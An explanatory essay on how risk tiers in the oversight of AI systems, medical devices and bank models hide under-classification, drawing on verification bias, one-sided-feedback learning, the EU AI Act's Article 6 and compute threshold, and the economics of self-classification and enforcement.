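# Risk tiers and undetected misclassification in the oversight of AI, medical devices and bank models

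## How risk tiers work and why errors in the lowest tier stay hidden

A risk tier is a category that sets how much checking a product, a model or an AI system receives. Regulators use tiers, as do banks that monitor their own software and AI companies that test their own models before release. No overseer has the staff to examine everything closely, and a full review takes the maker time and money even if the thing reviewed turns out to be safe, so overseers try to match the amount of checking to the risk. The low tier gets the lightest checks, or in some schemes no review at all, and it is usually the biggest tier. Black and Baldwin (2012) point out in *When risk-based regulation aims low* that high risks tend to sit in a fairly small share of firms and activities, which leaves most of what a regulator oversees near the bottom.

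The EU's AI Act of 2024 sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. It bans a short list of practices, places heavy duties on high-risk systems such as CV-sorting software, requires disclosure for chatbots and deepfakes, and has no rules for the rest. The high-risk duties start to apply in December 2027. The European Commission says the vast majority of AI systems now used in the EU, including spam filters, fall into the unregulated level.

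Regulators have sorted medical devices into classes for decades. In the United States the classes run from Class I to Class III, and most Class I devices, such as tongue depressors, reach the market without prior review by the Food and Drug Administration. A device's class depends heavily on its intended purpose, which is the use its maker states.

US banks use quantitative models to estimate credit losses, among other things. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a model's materiality, or how much it matters, depends on its purpose and its exposure (how far the bank's decisions rest on its output). If a bank judges a model immaterial, it may only need to identify the model, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material.

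AI companies apply the newest scheme to themselves. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published safety policies with capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards. Each company tests its own models, and if it finds that a model is below the thresholds, it releases the model with the ordinary protections.

In all four schemes, the developer, seller or user usually makes the first judgement about the tier. This is called self-classification. Verification is an independent check of that judgement. Residual duties are the requirements that still apply in the low tier, such as registration or monitoring.

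### Errors of placement

Under-classification puts something in a lower tier than its risk warrants, and over-classification puts it in a higher one. Either can happen to a single product even when the rule is sound. For example, the maker of a CV-sorting program might describe it as a general office tool and so keep it out of the AI Act's high-risk tier. This is an item-level error, and anyone who compares the program with the rule can find it.

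A rule-level error is harder to find because the rule itself puts a whole type of thing in too low a tier. Before the 2008 crisis, regulators held the orthodox view that it was enough to check each bank's financial stability separately, and they did not recognise the risk that came from the connections between banks (Baldwin and Black, 2016, *Driving priorities in risk-based regulation*). An inspector could have applied that approach flawlessly to every bank and still missed the danger. Black and Baldwin describe a similar problem in environmental regulation. One small farm that rinses its milking parlour into a stream poses a very low risk, but thousands of farms doing the same pose a huge one. A regulator who scores farms one at a time will correctly put each in the low tier and miss the combined risk.

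Over-classification is more likely to be noticed than under-classification. An over-classified system goes through the full review, where a competent reviewer may well conclude that it poses little risk, and its owner has reason to complain about having paid for the review. An under-classified system gets no such review, and its owner has little incentive to point out the error because it lightens their duties.

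The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, addresses both over-classification and under-classification. It narrows the definition of a "safety component", one of the routes into the high-risk tier, on the ground that the old wording risked stretching the tier too far. Legislators made that correction in July 2026, before the high-risk duties applied to any system, as part of a package whose preamble cites consultations with stakeholders. The regulation also bans AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, which the original Act had not prohibited. For this change, the preamble cites the widespread use of such systems and the harm to their victims. Under-classification can therefore come to light, but in this case it did so only after people could see the harm and trace it to its source.

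### A worked example

Suppose an overseer is responsible for 1,000 systems, of which 100 are truly high-risk. Whoever classifies the systems puts 80 of those 100 in the high tier, along with 50 harmless ones.

| | Truly high-risk | Truly harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High tier | 80 | 50 | 130 |
| Low tier | 20 | 850 | 870 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of dangerous systems that the classifier places in the high tier, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. If the overseer reviews only the high tier, it finds 80 dangerous systems and 50 harmless ones. Every dangerous system it knows about was in the high tier, so the apparent sensitivity is 80 out of 80, or 100%. That figure would be the same however many dangerous systems were in the low tier.

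By contrast, the overseer underestimates specificity, the share of harmless systems that the classifier correctly leaves in the low tier. Its true value is 850 out of 900, about 94%, but it appears to be zero because the only harmless systems the overseer has examined are the 50 wrongly placed in the high tier. The overseer's figure for the share of high-tier systems that belong there, 80 out of 130 or about 62%, is correct. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, a paper on the same difficulty in medicine, shows that such predictive values stay unbiased as long as the test result alone decides who gets checked.

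An overseer who learns from such a record is likely to conclude, wrongly, that the line should be raised, because all the visible mistakes are over-classifications. Suppose raising it moves 30 of the harmless systems and 10 of the dangerous ones into the low tier. The high tier now holds 70 dangerous systems and 20 harmless ones. Its hit rate has risen from 62% to 78%, and fewer owners have grounds to complain. Apparent sensitivity is still 100%, but true sensitivity has fallen to 70%.

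### Verification bias

Medical researchers have known about this problem for decades. In a screening programme, doctors give many people a cheap test and send mainly those who test positive for a more expensive or invasive definitive test. Cronin and Vickers (2008) give the PSA blood test for prostate cancer as a typical example in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose PSA is above some level, such as 4 nanograms per millilitre, so researchers have little information about cancer in men below it. Estimating the test's accuracy from the biopsied men alone overstates its sensitivity and understates its specificity, an error statisticians call verification bias. Researchers have often missed it in their own work. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites one review in which 26% of 145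 studies from 1976 to 1980 had unrecognised verification bias, and another in which 54% of 112 studies in major journals had the bias.

Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction in 1983. It uses the patients who did have the definitive test to estimate what the others would have shown. Let n₁ be the number of people who test positive and n₂ the number who test negative. Let p₁ be the share of *verified* positives who have the disease, and p₂ the share of *verified* negatives who have it. Then

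$$\text{corrected sensitivity} = \frac{n_1 p_1}{n_1 p_1 + n_2 p_2}$$

The numerator estimates how many sick people the test caught, and the denominator adds an estimate of how many it missed. Cronin and Vickers work through a made-up study of 500 patients. Of the 100 with an abnormal scan, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with a normal scan, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Counting only the biopsied patients gives a sensitivity of 50 out of 55, or 91%, and a specificity of 58%. The correction scales the 50 cancers up to about 67 (two thirds of 100) and the 5 up to 50 (an eighth of 400). Sensitivity falls to 57% and specificity rises to 91%, so the test is mediocre at finding cancer and very good at clearing healthy people.

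The formula's result can't be calculated for the 1,000 systems. The numerator is 80 and n₂ is 870, but p₂ is the share of dangerous systems among the low-tier systems that somebody has checked. Nobody has checked any, so p₂ is zero divided by zero. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures when comparing multiple screening tests* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) notes that the method's assumption fails by design when no one with a negative result gets the definitive test, and repeats a recommendation to verify a random sample of the negatives.

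Random selection is essential because the method assumes that verified negatives resemble unverified ones. In the prostate study that Day and colleagues analysed, 221 men tested negative on all three screening tests. Only one had a biopsy, because software had flagged a lesion on his MRI scan, so he was not representative of the other 220. Similarly, if an overseer opens low-tier files only after a complaint, an estimate of p₂ from those files would probably be too high.

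Even a proper sample can mislead if it contains only a few misses. In the 500-patient example, corrected sensitivity would be 63% with 4 missed cancers instead of 5, 77% with two, 87% with one and 100% with none. Cronin and Vickers found the same problem in published work. In 2004, Dannecker and colleagues had reported that a self-collected swab for human papillomavirus had a corrected sensitivity of 100% for cervical cancer. Of the study's 435 participants, 122 had the definitive examination, and none of those was a missed case. A single missed case among them would have lowered the figure to 70%. Screening programmes and tier schemes both aim for few misses, so the correction is least reliable in the settings where an overseer would want to use it.

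Errors can also stay hidden when a scheme checks the low tier by a less rigorous method than the high tier. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* reports that sensitivity and specificity are both overestimated when patients with a positive result get the better reference test and those with a negative result get a different one. A regulator that tests high-tier products in a laboratory but reads the paperwork of low-tier ones risks overestimating the accuracy of its classifications in the same way. The paperwork may agree with the low classification simply because the same person wrote both.

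### Learning with one-sided feedback

Verification bias concerns the measurement of a test that stays fixed. Computer scientists have studied a related problem in which the decision-maker is also trying to improve its decisions. Long, Helmbold and Littlestone (2000) gave this problem its standard treatment in *Apple tasting*. Apples arrive one at a time, and the learner must taste each one or throw it away. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one are both mistakes, but only tasting reveals which kind it was. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023) give two everyday versions in *Apple Tasting*. Users rarely check the messages that a spam filter has removed, so the filter's wrong removals go uncorrected. When a court keeps someone in prison because of a prediction that they will reoffend, nobody finds out what that person would have done outside.

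A full review corresponds to tasting, and placement in the low tier to throwing the apple away. The theory then puts a price on the missing feedback. Take a learner who hears the truth after every decision, and who makes at most M₊ over-classifications and M₋ under-classifications over T decisions. The 2000 result, as Raman and colleagues restate it, is that a learner with one-sided feedback can hold the expected number of mistakes to

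$$M_+ + 2\sqrt{T M_-}$$

The square root comes from a trade-off between unnecessary reviews and missed dangerous cases. The learner reviews a random share p of the cases it would otherwise have passed without review. Over T decisions, this wastes at most about pT reviews on harmless cases. The learner is corrected about a dangerous case only when a review happens to land on one, so each correction takes about 1/p misses, or M₋/p misses in all. The sum pT + M₋/p is smallest when p equals √(M₋/T), where it equals 2√(TM₋). With M₊ and M₋ both 5 and 1,000 decisions, the bound is 10 mistakes under full feedback and about 146 under one-sided feedback, with roughly 7% of the apparently safe cases going to review. These bounds cover the worst possible sequence of cases, and an ordinary sequence may produce far fewer mistakes.

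Raman and colleagues also give two examples that show how lopsided the problem is. In the first, exactly one of infinitely many types of system is dangerous. With full feedback, the learner identifies it after one mistake. With one-sided feedback, a learner who puts everything in the low tier never identifies it, however often it appears. The only way to search for it is to review many harmless systems, and the expected number of mistakes grows with the square root of the number of decisions. In the second example, exactly one type is harmless. The learner reviews everything, so it identifies the harmless type the first time it appears and makes only one mistake. A rule-level error closely resembles the first example, because one type is in the wrong tier and nothing that happens in the high tier will reveal it.

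In theory, the spot checks don't have to be random. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* presents a broadly applicable method that uses no randomness, though its bound on mistakes is somewhat looser. Every method still requires checking some items that would otherwise be skipped.

### What regulators do about low risks

Black and Baldwin, who worked with the four environmental regulators of England and Wales, Scotland, Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland, observe that "low risk" in practice means low priority. The label describes a site's place in the agency's queue, which may not match the danger the site poses to a river.

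Black and Baldwin give several reasons why an agency cannot ignore its lowest-risk sites. Risks change, for example when a factory switches to a new process or waste begins to pile up at a site that used to move it on quickly. Some sites are low-risk only because good managers keep a serious hazard under control. Black and Baldwin call this a *net* low risk, and it can rise when those managers leave or grow complacent, or when the regulator cuts back its inspections. The public may also disagree with the ranking. Smells and noise do modest environmental damage but cause a great deal of anger, and after an accident at a low-priority site, it is hard to explain why the site was a low priority and will remain one. The law also often requires an agency to oversee activities that it would leave alone based on its own analysis.

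Most officials surveyed for the study thought their agencies were good at noticing when a risk had changed, but many also wrote that spotting such changes was very hard and often happened in response to complaints. Black and Baldwin are wary of the favourable ratings, because satisfied staff may have a good system or may not have thought hard about it. They note that officials in more senior policy posts were less satisfied than those in the field. As an example of how infrequent routine contact can be, they cite the Health and Safety Executive, the British workplace regulator, which at the time inspected a firm on average once every 14.5 years.

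Regulators still have reason to use tiers. Black and Baldwin stress that resources are close to zero-sum, so time spent at low-risk sites is unavailable for high-risk ones. They also cite evidence that inspections can have little effect on compliance, and that longer gaps between visits barely change the rate at which compliance decays. An agency that visits low-risk sites less often may therefore lose less than expected, although this evidence is about whether firms follow the rules and has little bearing on whether they are in the right tier.

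In the example of the 1,000 systems, tiers let the overseer find many more dangerous systems with the same staff. Suppose the overseer has staff for 130 full reviews, and a full review always recognises a dangerous system. Using those reviews on the high tier would find 80 of the 100 dangerous systems, while using them on systems chosen at random would find about 13. The overseer could instead give every system 13% of a full review, but these brief reviews would have to catch four out of five dangerous systems to match the tiered scheme. Some hazards are obvious enough to be caught this way, but those that take weeks of testing to find are not.

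If the overseer moves even 13 of the 130 reviews from the high tier to a random selection from the low tier, about 8 dangerous systems in the high tier go unreviewed, and the expected gain is 0.3 of a dangerous system found in the low tier. Judged by the number of dangerous systems found, this is a large net loss, and a manager with a tight budget will see it that way. But the calculation assumes that 20 of the 870 low-tier systems are dangerous, which the overseer in the example does not know and can learn only by reviewing low-tier systems. It also gives every find the same value, although when the error is in the rule that assigns the tiers, finding one dangerous system in the low tier can expose every other system of its type.

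## Drawing the line between tiers: the EU AI Act's test for high-risk systems

Article 6 of the AI Act is the rule for judging whether a system has been wrongly placed in a low tier. It contains two routes into the high-risk tier and an exemption for some systems that fall under one of them. The company that develops a system, which the Act calls the provider, applies the article to its own product before selling it. National market surveillance authorities may check the classification afterwards.

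The article leaves much open to interpretation, so the Act also requires the European Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples. The Commission missed its first deadline of February 2026, according to Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. It published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) for consultation on 19 May. The guidelines were still a draft on 30 July, when the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) reviewed the state of the Commission's guidance, and no final version seems to have followed by late November. The final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but providers and authorities have little else to guide them.

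### The product-safety route

Article 6(1) sets two conditions. The AI system must be a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU product laws listed in Annex I of the Act, such as those on toys, lifts and medical devices. The product must also require a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body examines it before sale.

The second condition makes the AI Act's test depend on earlier product laws. If a product law does not require an outside assessment for a type of product, the AI in that product cannot become high-risk by this route, however much depends on it. Medical software is the most contested case because the outcome depends on the device's class. Any under-classification under the earlier law carries over into the AI Act.

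The European Union's amending regulation of July 2026 narrowed this route to high-risk status in two ways. An outside assessment no longer counts if it is required only for reasons other than health and safety, such as interference with radio signals. Machinery has moved to a separate part of Annex I, and the machinery law will contain its own version of the AI requirements. The regulation also confirms that high-risk systems do not always need an outside review. If a product law lets manufacturers assess their own products against harmonised standards (technical standards that the EU has recognised for the purpose), they can still do so, provided they also apply recognised standards or specifications covering the AI Act's requirements.

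### The listed uses and the way out

The other route, in Article 6(2), relies on Annex III, which names eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only the specific uses listed within each area count. That makes the rule fairly predictable, but a dangerous use that nobody thought of in 2024 stays in a lower tier until the Commission adds it to the list. The Act provides for a yearly review of the list, which is a direct but slow remedy for rule-level errors.

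A provider cannot lower a system's risk tier by putting a person in charge of the final decision. The European Commission reasons that human involvement does not change a system's purpose, and that human oversight is already a requirement for high-risk systems.

Article 6(3) then lets a provider exempt a system on the list if it meets at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade applied for.
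- It improves the result of a human activity that is already complete, for example by flagging contradictions in a finished report. A system that proposes a substantially different result does not qualify.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, as when a program looks for anomalies in a teacher's grading. It must not replace or influence the earlier human judgement without proper human review.
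- It performs a preparatory task, such as indexing files or pointing a benefits official to the relevant legal provisions. A recommendation about a particular case goes too far.

The Commission wants providers to read these conditions narrowly. It also makes clear that they are the whole test, so a provider does not have to ask separately whether its system is dangerous. A system that meets one condition may count as posing no significant risk even though some risks remain. Providers therefore judge the type of task, which is easier than judging harm, and this works as long as procedural tasks really are harmless. For example, the Commission would exempt a program that files visa documents into fixed folders, provided the program does not judge or hide anything. If it regularly puts proof of income in the wrong folder, an official may miss it and refuse the visa. The rule would be at fault,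 because the provider would have classified the system correctly.

A system on the Annex III list that profiles people can never use the exemption and is always high-risk. The Act takes its definition of profiling from EU data protection law, which defines it as automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability, health or performance at work. Grouping people by age or height isn't necessarily profiling, because it involves no judgement or prediction. The people profiled don't have to be the ones the decision is about. The Commission describes a tool that checks whether recruiters are departing from company policy and evaluates the recruiters' characteristics in the process. The tool might otherwise fit the condition on decision patterns, but it stays in the high tier because it profiles the recruiters.

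The duties for listed uses start on 2 December 2027 and those for the product route on 2 August 2028. If a system's type and model was lawfully on the market before the Act's cut-off date, the duties do not apply until the provider significantly changes its design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. Two equally risky CV-ranking programs can therefore get very different amounts of checking, depending on when they launched.

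### One hiring tool under six descriptions

Recruitment is on the Annex III list, and the Commission's draft gives more than a dozen recruitment examples. If a company builds a program that reads job applications, the tier depends on what the company says the program does.

| Described purpose | Outcome in the draft | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Extracts information from CVs and files it in a database that recruiters can search | Exempt | Limited function with no material effect on selection |
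| Checks a lawyer's bar membership against the official register | Exempt | Only confirms or fails to confirm a fact |
| Looks for bias in past hiring, using anonymised data | Exempt | The human decisions are already complete |
| Scores CVs against a job description and lists the top five | High-risk | The scores are a primary input to the decision |
| Searches online profiles and CV databases by a recruiter's criteria and produces a shortlist | High-risk | Filters and identifies candidates |
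| Advises a candidate on adapting a CV to a vacancy | Not a listed use | The candidate runs it, outside the employer's control |

A single language model could do all six jobs. Suppose the company starts with the searchable database and claims the exemption. A year later it adds a "best match" button that ranks applicants by how well they suit the vacancy. The program now evaluates people, so its purpose includes a listed use and none of the four conditions applies. Ranking applicants this way is also profiling, which would rule out the exemption by itself. The company would not regain the exemption by removing the button from its sales brochure while the instructions for use still explain it.

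The hardest boundary to draw in the table is between the searchable database and the shortlisting tool. A recruiter who searches 400 CVs for "five years of payroll experience" and gets back 12 names has something close to a shortlist. The exemption seems right if the program only matched words in a field that applicants filled in, but the program looks like the high-risk tool if it inferred who had equivalent experience and ranked the most promising applicants first. Many real products probably fall between these two cases, and the draft does not say where the exemption ends. The Commission is itself inconsistent about the CV database, which it calls a narrow procedural task while citing the condition for preparatory tasks.

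A similar distinction applies to programs that write job descriptions. If a recruiter supplies the tasks and required qualifications and the program only turns them into text, the Commission would exempt it. If the program works out the qualifications itself, it is high-risk, because they shape who can get the job.

A provider cannot avoid the high tier by splitting a program into modules. If one module extracts skills, another compares them with the vacancy and a third sorts the results, each might look procedural on its own. The European Commission would treat them as one system if their joint output materially influences decisions about individuals, and would do the same for AI agents that work together. A module keeps its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and does not contribute to the decision.

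### How intended purpose moves the tier

The Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends, as set out in its instructions, promotional material, statements and technical documentation. The provider therefore writes the description on which its system's tier depends. Misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose, even when the provider could easily foresee it.

The European Commission limits this freedom in two ways. First, if a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's purpose, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable. Second, ruling out high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote them, because any limit has to be concrete and appear in all the materials. A system would still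 be high-risk if its terms prohibit use in hiring but the company's website promotes a customer's use of it to rank job applicants.

This reading matters most for general-purpose assistants. Taken at face value, it puts an assistant advertised for every kind of office work into the high-risk tier, because office work includes hiring. A provider could fairly object that this is over-classification on a huge scale, since most customers will only write emails with it. Under the Commission's reading, the provider can avoid this by excluding the listed uses clearly and everywhere. But the tier still depends on the provider's wording, so a provider that consistently describes a narrow purpose keeps its low tier even if a large share of its customers use the product to rank applicants.

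Responsibility can pass to the customer. Under Article 25, anyone who changes the intended purpose of a system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. The original provider must normally help by supplying documentation and technical access, unless it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A clear exclusion therefore protects the original provider from both the high-risk duties and the duty to help. The new provider may be a small employer that pasted 200 applications into an AI office assistant and asked for a ranking, and it may not realise that the Act's risk tiers are relevant.

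Under the draft, contradictions between a company's documents are useful evidence for an authority checking classifications. Comparing the company's terms with its advertisements takes little effort and requires no access to the software. The comparison won't reveal a problem if the documents agree with each other but don't match how people use the product. To find that mismatch, the authority would need usage records or customer reports.

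### What counts as a safety component

Intended purpose also became more important on the product-safety route in July 2026, when the European Union changed the definition of a safety component. The Annex III entry on critical infrastructure uses the same term, so the change affects both routes into the high tier.

Under the original definition, a component qualified if it fulfilled a safety function or if its failure would endanger people or property. The new definition keeps both tests but specifies the first. A component now fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety. A new Article 6(1a) excludes systems that serve only convenience, quality control, automation, help for users, or the optimisation of performance or efficiency, as long as these functions have nothing to do with safety. Article 6(1b) overrides that exclusion for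 any system whose failure would endanger health and safety.

The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that the Commission's draft guidelines had already separated safety functions from optimisation and quality control. Many cases are easy to classify under either wording. *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, a summary of the draft, lists collision detection in machinery and gas monitoring in explosive environments as safety components, and gives music recommendations in a connected toy as an example of something that isn't.

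Besides worrying that the high-risk tier covered too much, legislators argued that the law needed to be clearer because providers could not tell from the old wording whether a system qualified. The contrary reading is that the new text gives providers a list of labels to choose from. The preamble describes the safety function as something the provider determines, so a company that wants to avoid the high-risk tier has a reason to call a function "convenience" or "optimisation".

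Article 6(1b) works well against the crudest form of relabelling. A system that stops a lift door from closing on a passenger endangers people when it fails, however its provider describes it. The article works less well when a failure leads to harm through several steps. For example, a program that schedules lift maintenance, which its provider could honestly describe as improving service efficiency, might wrongly postpone the replacement of a worn brake. The provider might argue that this failure endangers nobody, because an emergency mechanism would stop the cabin and an inspector would find the wear at the next visit. An authority might reply that those safeguards sometimes fail too. The text does not specify whether to judge the program alone or together with the safeguards around it, and the provider makes the initial assessment.

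The preamble explains the new definition's purpose test but not its failure test. The preamble of an EU law cannot override its articles, but a provider that relies on the preamble could easily put its system in the wrong tier in good faith.

### The dispute over the exemption

The Commission's 2021 proposal treated every system with a listed use as high-risk, without exemption. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed letting providers argue that a listed system posed no significant risk. They would have had to notify the national authority, which would have had three months to object. The negotiations that autumn moved towards a set of conditions that providers would apply themselves.

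Euractiv, a news outlet covering EU politics, reported in October 2023 that the Parliament's legal service had criticised the draft text. The lawyers were concerned that it gave developers too much latitude to judge their own systems, which was at odds with the Act's aim of legal certainty. More than a hundred civil society organisations had already called for the exemption to be removed. Technology companies and their trade associations defended it, arguing that the listed areas contain many trivial tools and that heavy duties should depend on actual risk. The final Act kept self-assessment without prior approval, though providers must document and register the systems they exempt.

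The 2026 draft contains evidence for both sides. The European Commission places systems that schedule interviews or email applicants to acknowledge their applications within the listed use of recruitment, but then exempts them. Without an exemption, they would carry the same duties as a program that ranks candidates, which is hard to defend. But the trouble over the CV database is the kind of uncertainty the lawyers had in mind. The Parliament's June version would have been more expensive to run, but an official would have looked at the doubtful cases before the products reached the market.

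### How often the answer is unclear

The best-known attempt to measure the uncertainty predates the final Act. In March 2023 appliedAI, a German organisation that promotes the use of AI in business, published a study of 106 AI systems used in company functions such as marketing, human resources and customer service. appliedAI judged 18% to be high-risk and 42% low-risk, and could not classify the other 40%. The high-risk share of the sample could therefore have been anywhere from 18% to 58%, whereas the Commission's impact assessment had assumed 5% to 15% for AI systems in general. The unclear cases mainly involved critical infrastructure, employment, law enforcement and product safety.

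These figures are out of date, because lawmakers have since added the exemption and changed the definition of a safety component, and the draft guidelines settle some questions that were open in 2023. appliedAI selected the systems in the sample, so the percentages don't describe the whole market. The study also measured how often one group of assessors was unsure, not how often assessors disagree. Two companies could each be confident about the same type of product and still put it in different tiers. To measure disagreement, a researcher would have to give several assessors identical product descriptions, have them work separately, and compare their answers.

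Even so, the figures illustrate how many high-risk systems self-classification could miss when the borderline group is that large. Suppose half of the unclear systems were truly high-risk, and every provider, acting in good faith, resolved its doubts in its own favour. The high tier would then contain the 18% of systems that were clearly high-risk and miss another 20%, so the scheme's sensitivity would be 18 out of 38, or 47%. If all the unclear systems were high-risk, it would be 31%.

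### A line made of numbers

The Act uses training compute to draw one of its lines between general-purpose AI models, the large models on which companies build many different products. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that a computer performs. Those capabilities lead to the Act's heaviest duties for such models, including safety evaluations and incident reporting. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will.

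Developers can estimate the number before training starts. For the usual kind of language model, a standard approximation is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. The factor of 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the line. With 17 trillion tokens it needs about 1.02 × 10²⁵ and is above it. Two honest people with the same records should get roughly the same answer, which is more than anyone can promise about a "preparatory task".

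The same precision lets a developer stop just below the line. Training on 16 trillion tokens uses 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and produces a model that is probably almost as capable as the one above the line. Compute is also only a proxy for danger. As training methods improve, developers can get the same abilities from less compute, and a model can do better on hard problems by working longer on each answer, which adds nothing to the training total. The models that fall below a fixed threshold will therefore tend to become more capable over time. That would be a rule-level error, which checking the arithmetic won't reveal.

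The Act has some protection against this. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its abilities or its number of users, and can also change the threshold. A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model does not pose systemic risks. But these decisions require the kind of judgement that the threshold was supposed to avoid.

The number is also only as reliable as the records behind it, which the developer holds. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which three civil society groups and their supporters ask EU leaders to build the capacity to verify what providers declare, including their compute use. An authority can make a rough check from outside. Suppose it knows that a company trained a model on 10,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and that the chips ran at about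 40% of their capacity. Together they would have performed 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and reached a total of 10²⁵ after about 29 days. If the company declares 10²⁴ after two months of training, something is wrong. If it declares 9 × 10²⁴ after four weeks, the authority can't tell whether the model is over the threshold, because a small error in the 40% estimate would change the answer.

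## Working out what a low classification is worth to the classifier

A provider that sorts its own product into a tier also pays for the result. Economists have a standard way of working out when someone in that position would cheat. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, assumes that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from spending their time and resources on something else. On this view, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different costs and benefits. Heyes (1998), in *Making Things Stick*, applies the idea to firms under environmental rules. Let c be the cost of complying, π the probability that the regulator detects a violation, and P the penalty. A firm that cares only about its average profit complies if and only if

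$$c \le \pi P$$

For a self-classifier, c is what the low tier saves in testing, paperwork and delay. Suppose that the high tier's duties would cost the provider of a CV-ranking program €200,000, and that the fine for wrongly calling the program low-risk is €1 million. If the authority checks 30% of low-tier products and always recognises a wrong classification, the expected fine is €300,000, so the provider loses €100,000 on average by misclassifying the program. If the authority checks only 10%, the expected fine falls to €100,000, and the provider gains €100,000 on average by misclassifying it.

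### When the tier lowers the chance of detection

Under-classifying a product reduces the chance of detection, because it moves the product to the tier the authority checks least. Most offences don't have this effect. A speeding driver, for example, passes the same patrols as everyone else. When deciding whether to under-classify, a provider therefore compares its savings with the rate of checking in the low tier. Heavier checking in the high tier doesn't deter under-classification, and may encourage it by raising the cost of being in the high tier.

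Suppose a market has 100 providers, each with a truly high-risk system. Their compliance costs are spread evenly from zero to €400,000, and the fine is still €1 million.

| Share of low tier checked | Expected fine | Providers who answer "low" | Wrong classifications found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | €300,000 | 25 | 7.5 |
| 10% | €100,000 | 75 | 7.5 |
| 2% | €20,000 | 95 | 1.9 |

When the authority cuts its checks from 30% to 10%, the number of wrong classifications triples and the number it finds stays the same. At 2%, nearly every provider is cheating and the authority finds about two cases. An authority that only counts its cases would think the market had become more honest. Heyes notes the same paradox in pollution control, where published compliance rates are likely to rise as inspections become less intense. The authority can recover the true number of wrong classifications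 by dividing the number found by the share of products checked, as long as it picks the products at random.

An authority could in principle make up for rare checks with bigger fines. For the provider that saves €200,000, a 2% chance of detection would require a fine of at least €10 million. Becker's followers take seriously the idea that rare detection with heavy punishment may be the cheapest way to enforce a rule. But Heyes points out that inspectors sometimes accuse the innocent, which is one reason legislators and courts resist very harsh penalties. Small companies may also be unable to pay, and raising a fine beyond what they can pay adds no deterrence. The AI Act allows fines for providers that misclassify a system to escape the Act's duties, but their effect also depends on the size of the fine multiplied by the chance of detection.

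Tougher penalties in the high tier can backfire. Heyes cites work by Livernois and McKenna showing that higher pollution fines can increase pollution when firms report their own emissions, because the fines weaken the incentive to report honestly. Similarly, a provider in a tiered scheme can avoid a stricter high tier by declaring that its product belongs in a lower one.

### Harrington's two groups

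The simple calculation predicts much more cheating than regulators observed. Many firms obeyed environmental rules even though inspections were rare and fines were small. In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington offered an explanation in which the regulator divides firms into a trusted group that it inspects rarely and a distrusted group that it inspects often. A trusted firm caught breaking the rules moves to the distrusted group, and has a chance of moving back each time it passes an inspection there.

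Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, chose values for the model's parameters and tested it on students. In one version, compliance costs 200 per period. The regulator inspects 20% of the trusted group and fines violators 50, and it inspects 50% of the distrusted group and fines violators 300. A distrusted firm that passes an inspection has a 90% chance of returning to the trusted group. The game has a 90% chance of continuing after each period.

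A firm in the distrusted group that violates expects to pay a fine of 150 this period, which is 50 less than complying would cost. But complying also gives it a 45% chance of moving to the trusted group (a 50% chance of inspection times a 90% chance of return). In the model's solution, a firm in the trusted group expects to pay about 277 less over the rest of the game. The prospect of moving is therefore worth 0.45 × 0.9 × 277, or about 112. The firm complies because this is more than the extra 50 that complying costs.

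Lighter checks for the trusted group give firms a reason to comply beyond the fine itself, an effect economists call leverage. If the regulator abolished that group and inspected everyone at the 50% rate, the expected fine would be 150 and no firm would spend 200 to avoid it. With both groups, about 31% of firms comply at any time in the long run, and the regulator inspects only about 29% of firms per period.

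All of that compliance comes from the distrusted group. Firms in the trusted group cheat until an inspector catches them, because their expected fine is only 10. Cason and Gangadharan's 114 students roughly followed this pattern, though less sharply than the model predicts. With these numbers, they violated in 89% of their decisions in the trusted group and 37% in the distrusted one. When the chance of return fell from 90% to 10%, violations in the distrusted group rose to 49%, but the model predicts 100%. In the trusted group, most students complied only when compliance cost 7, which is less than the expected fine.

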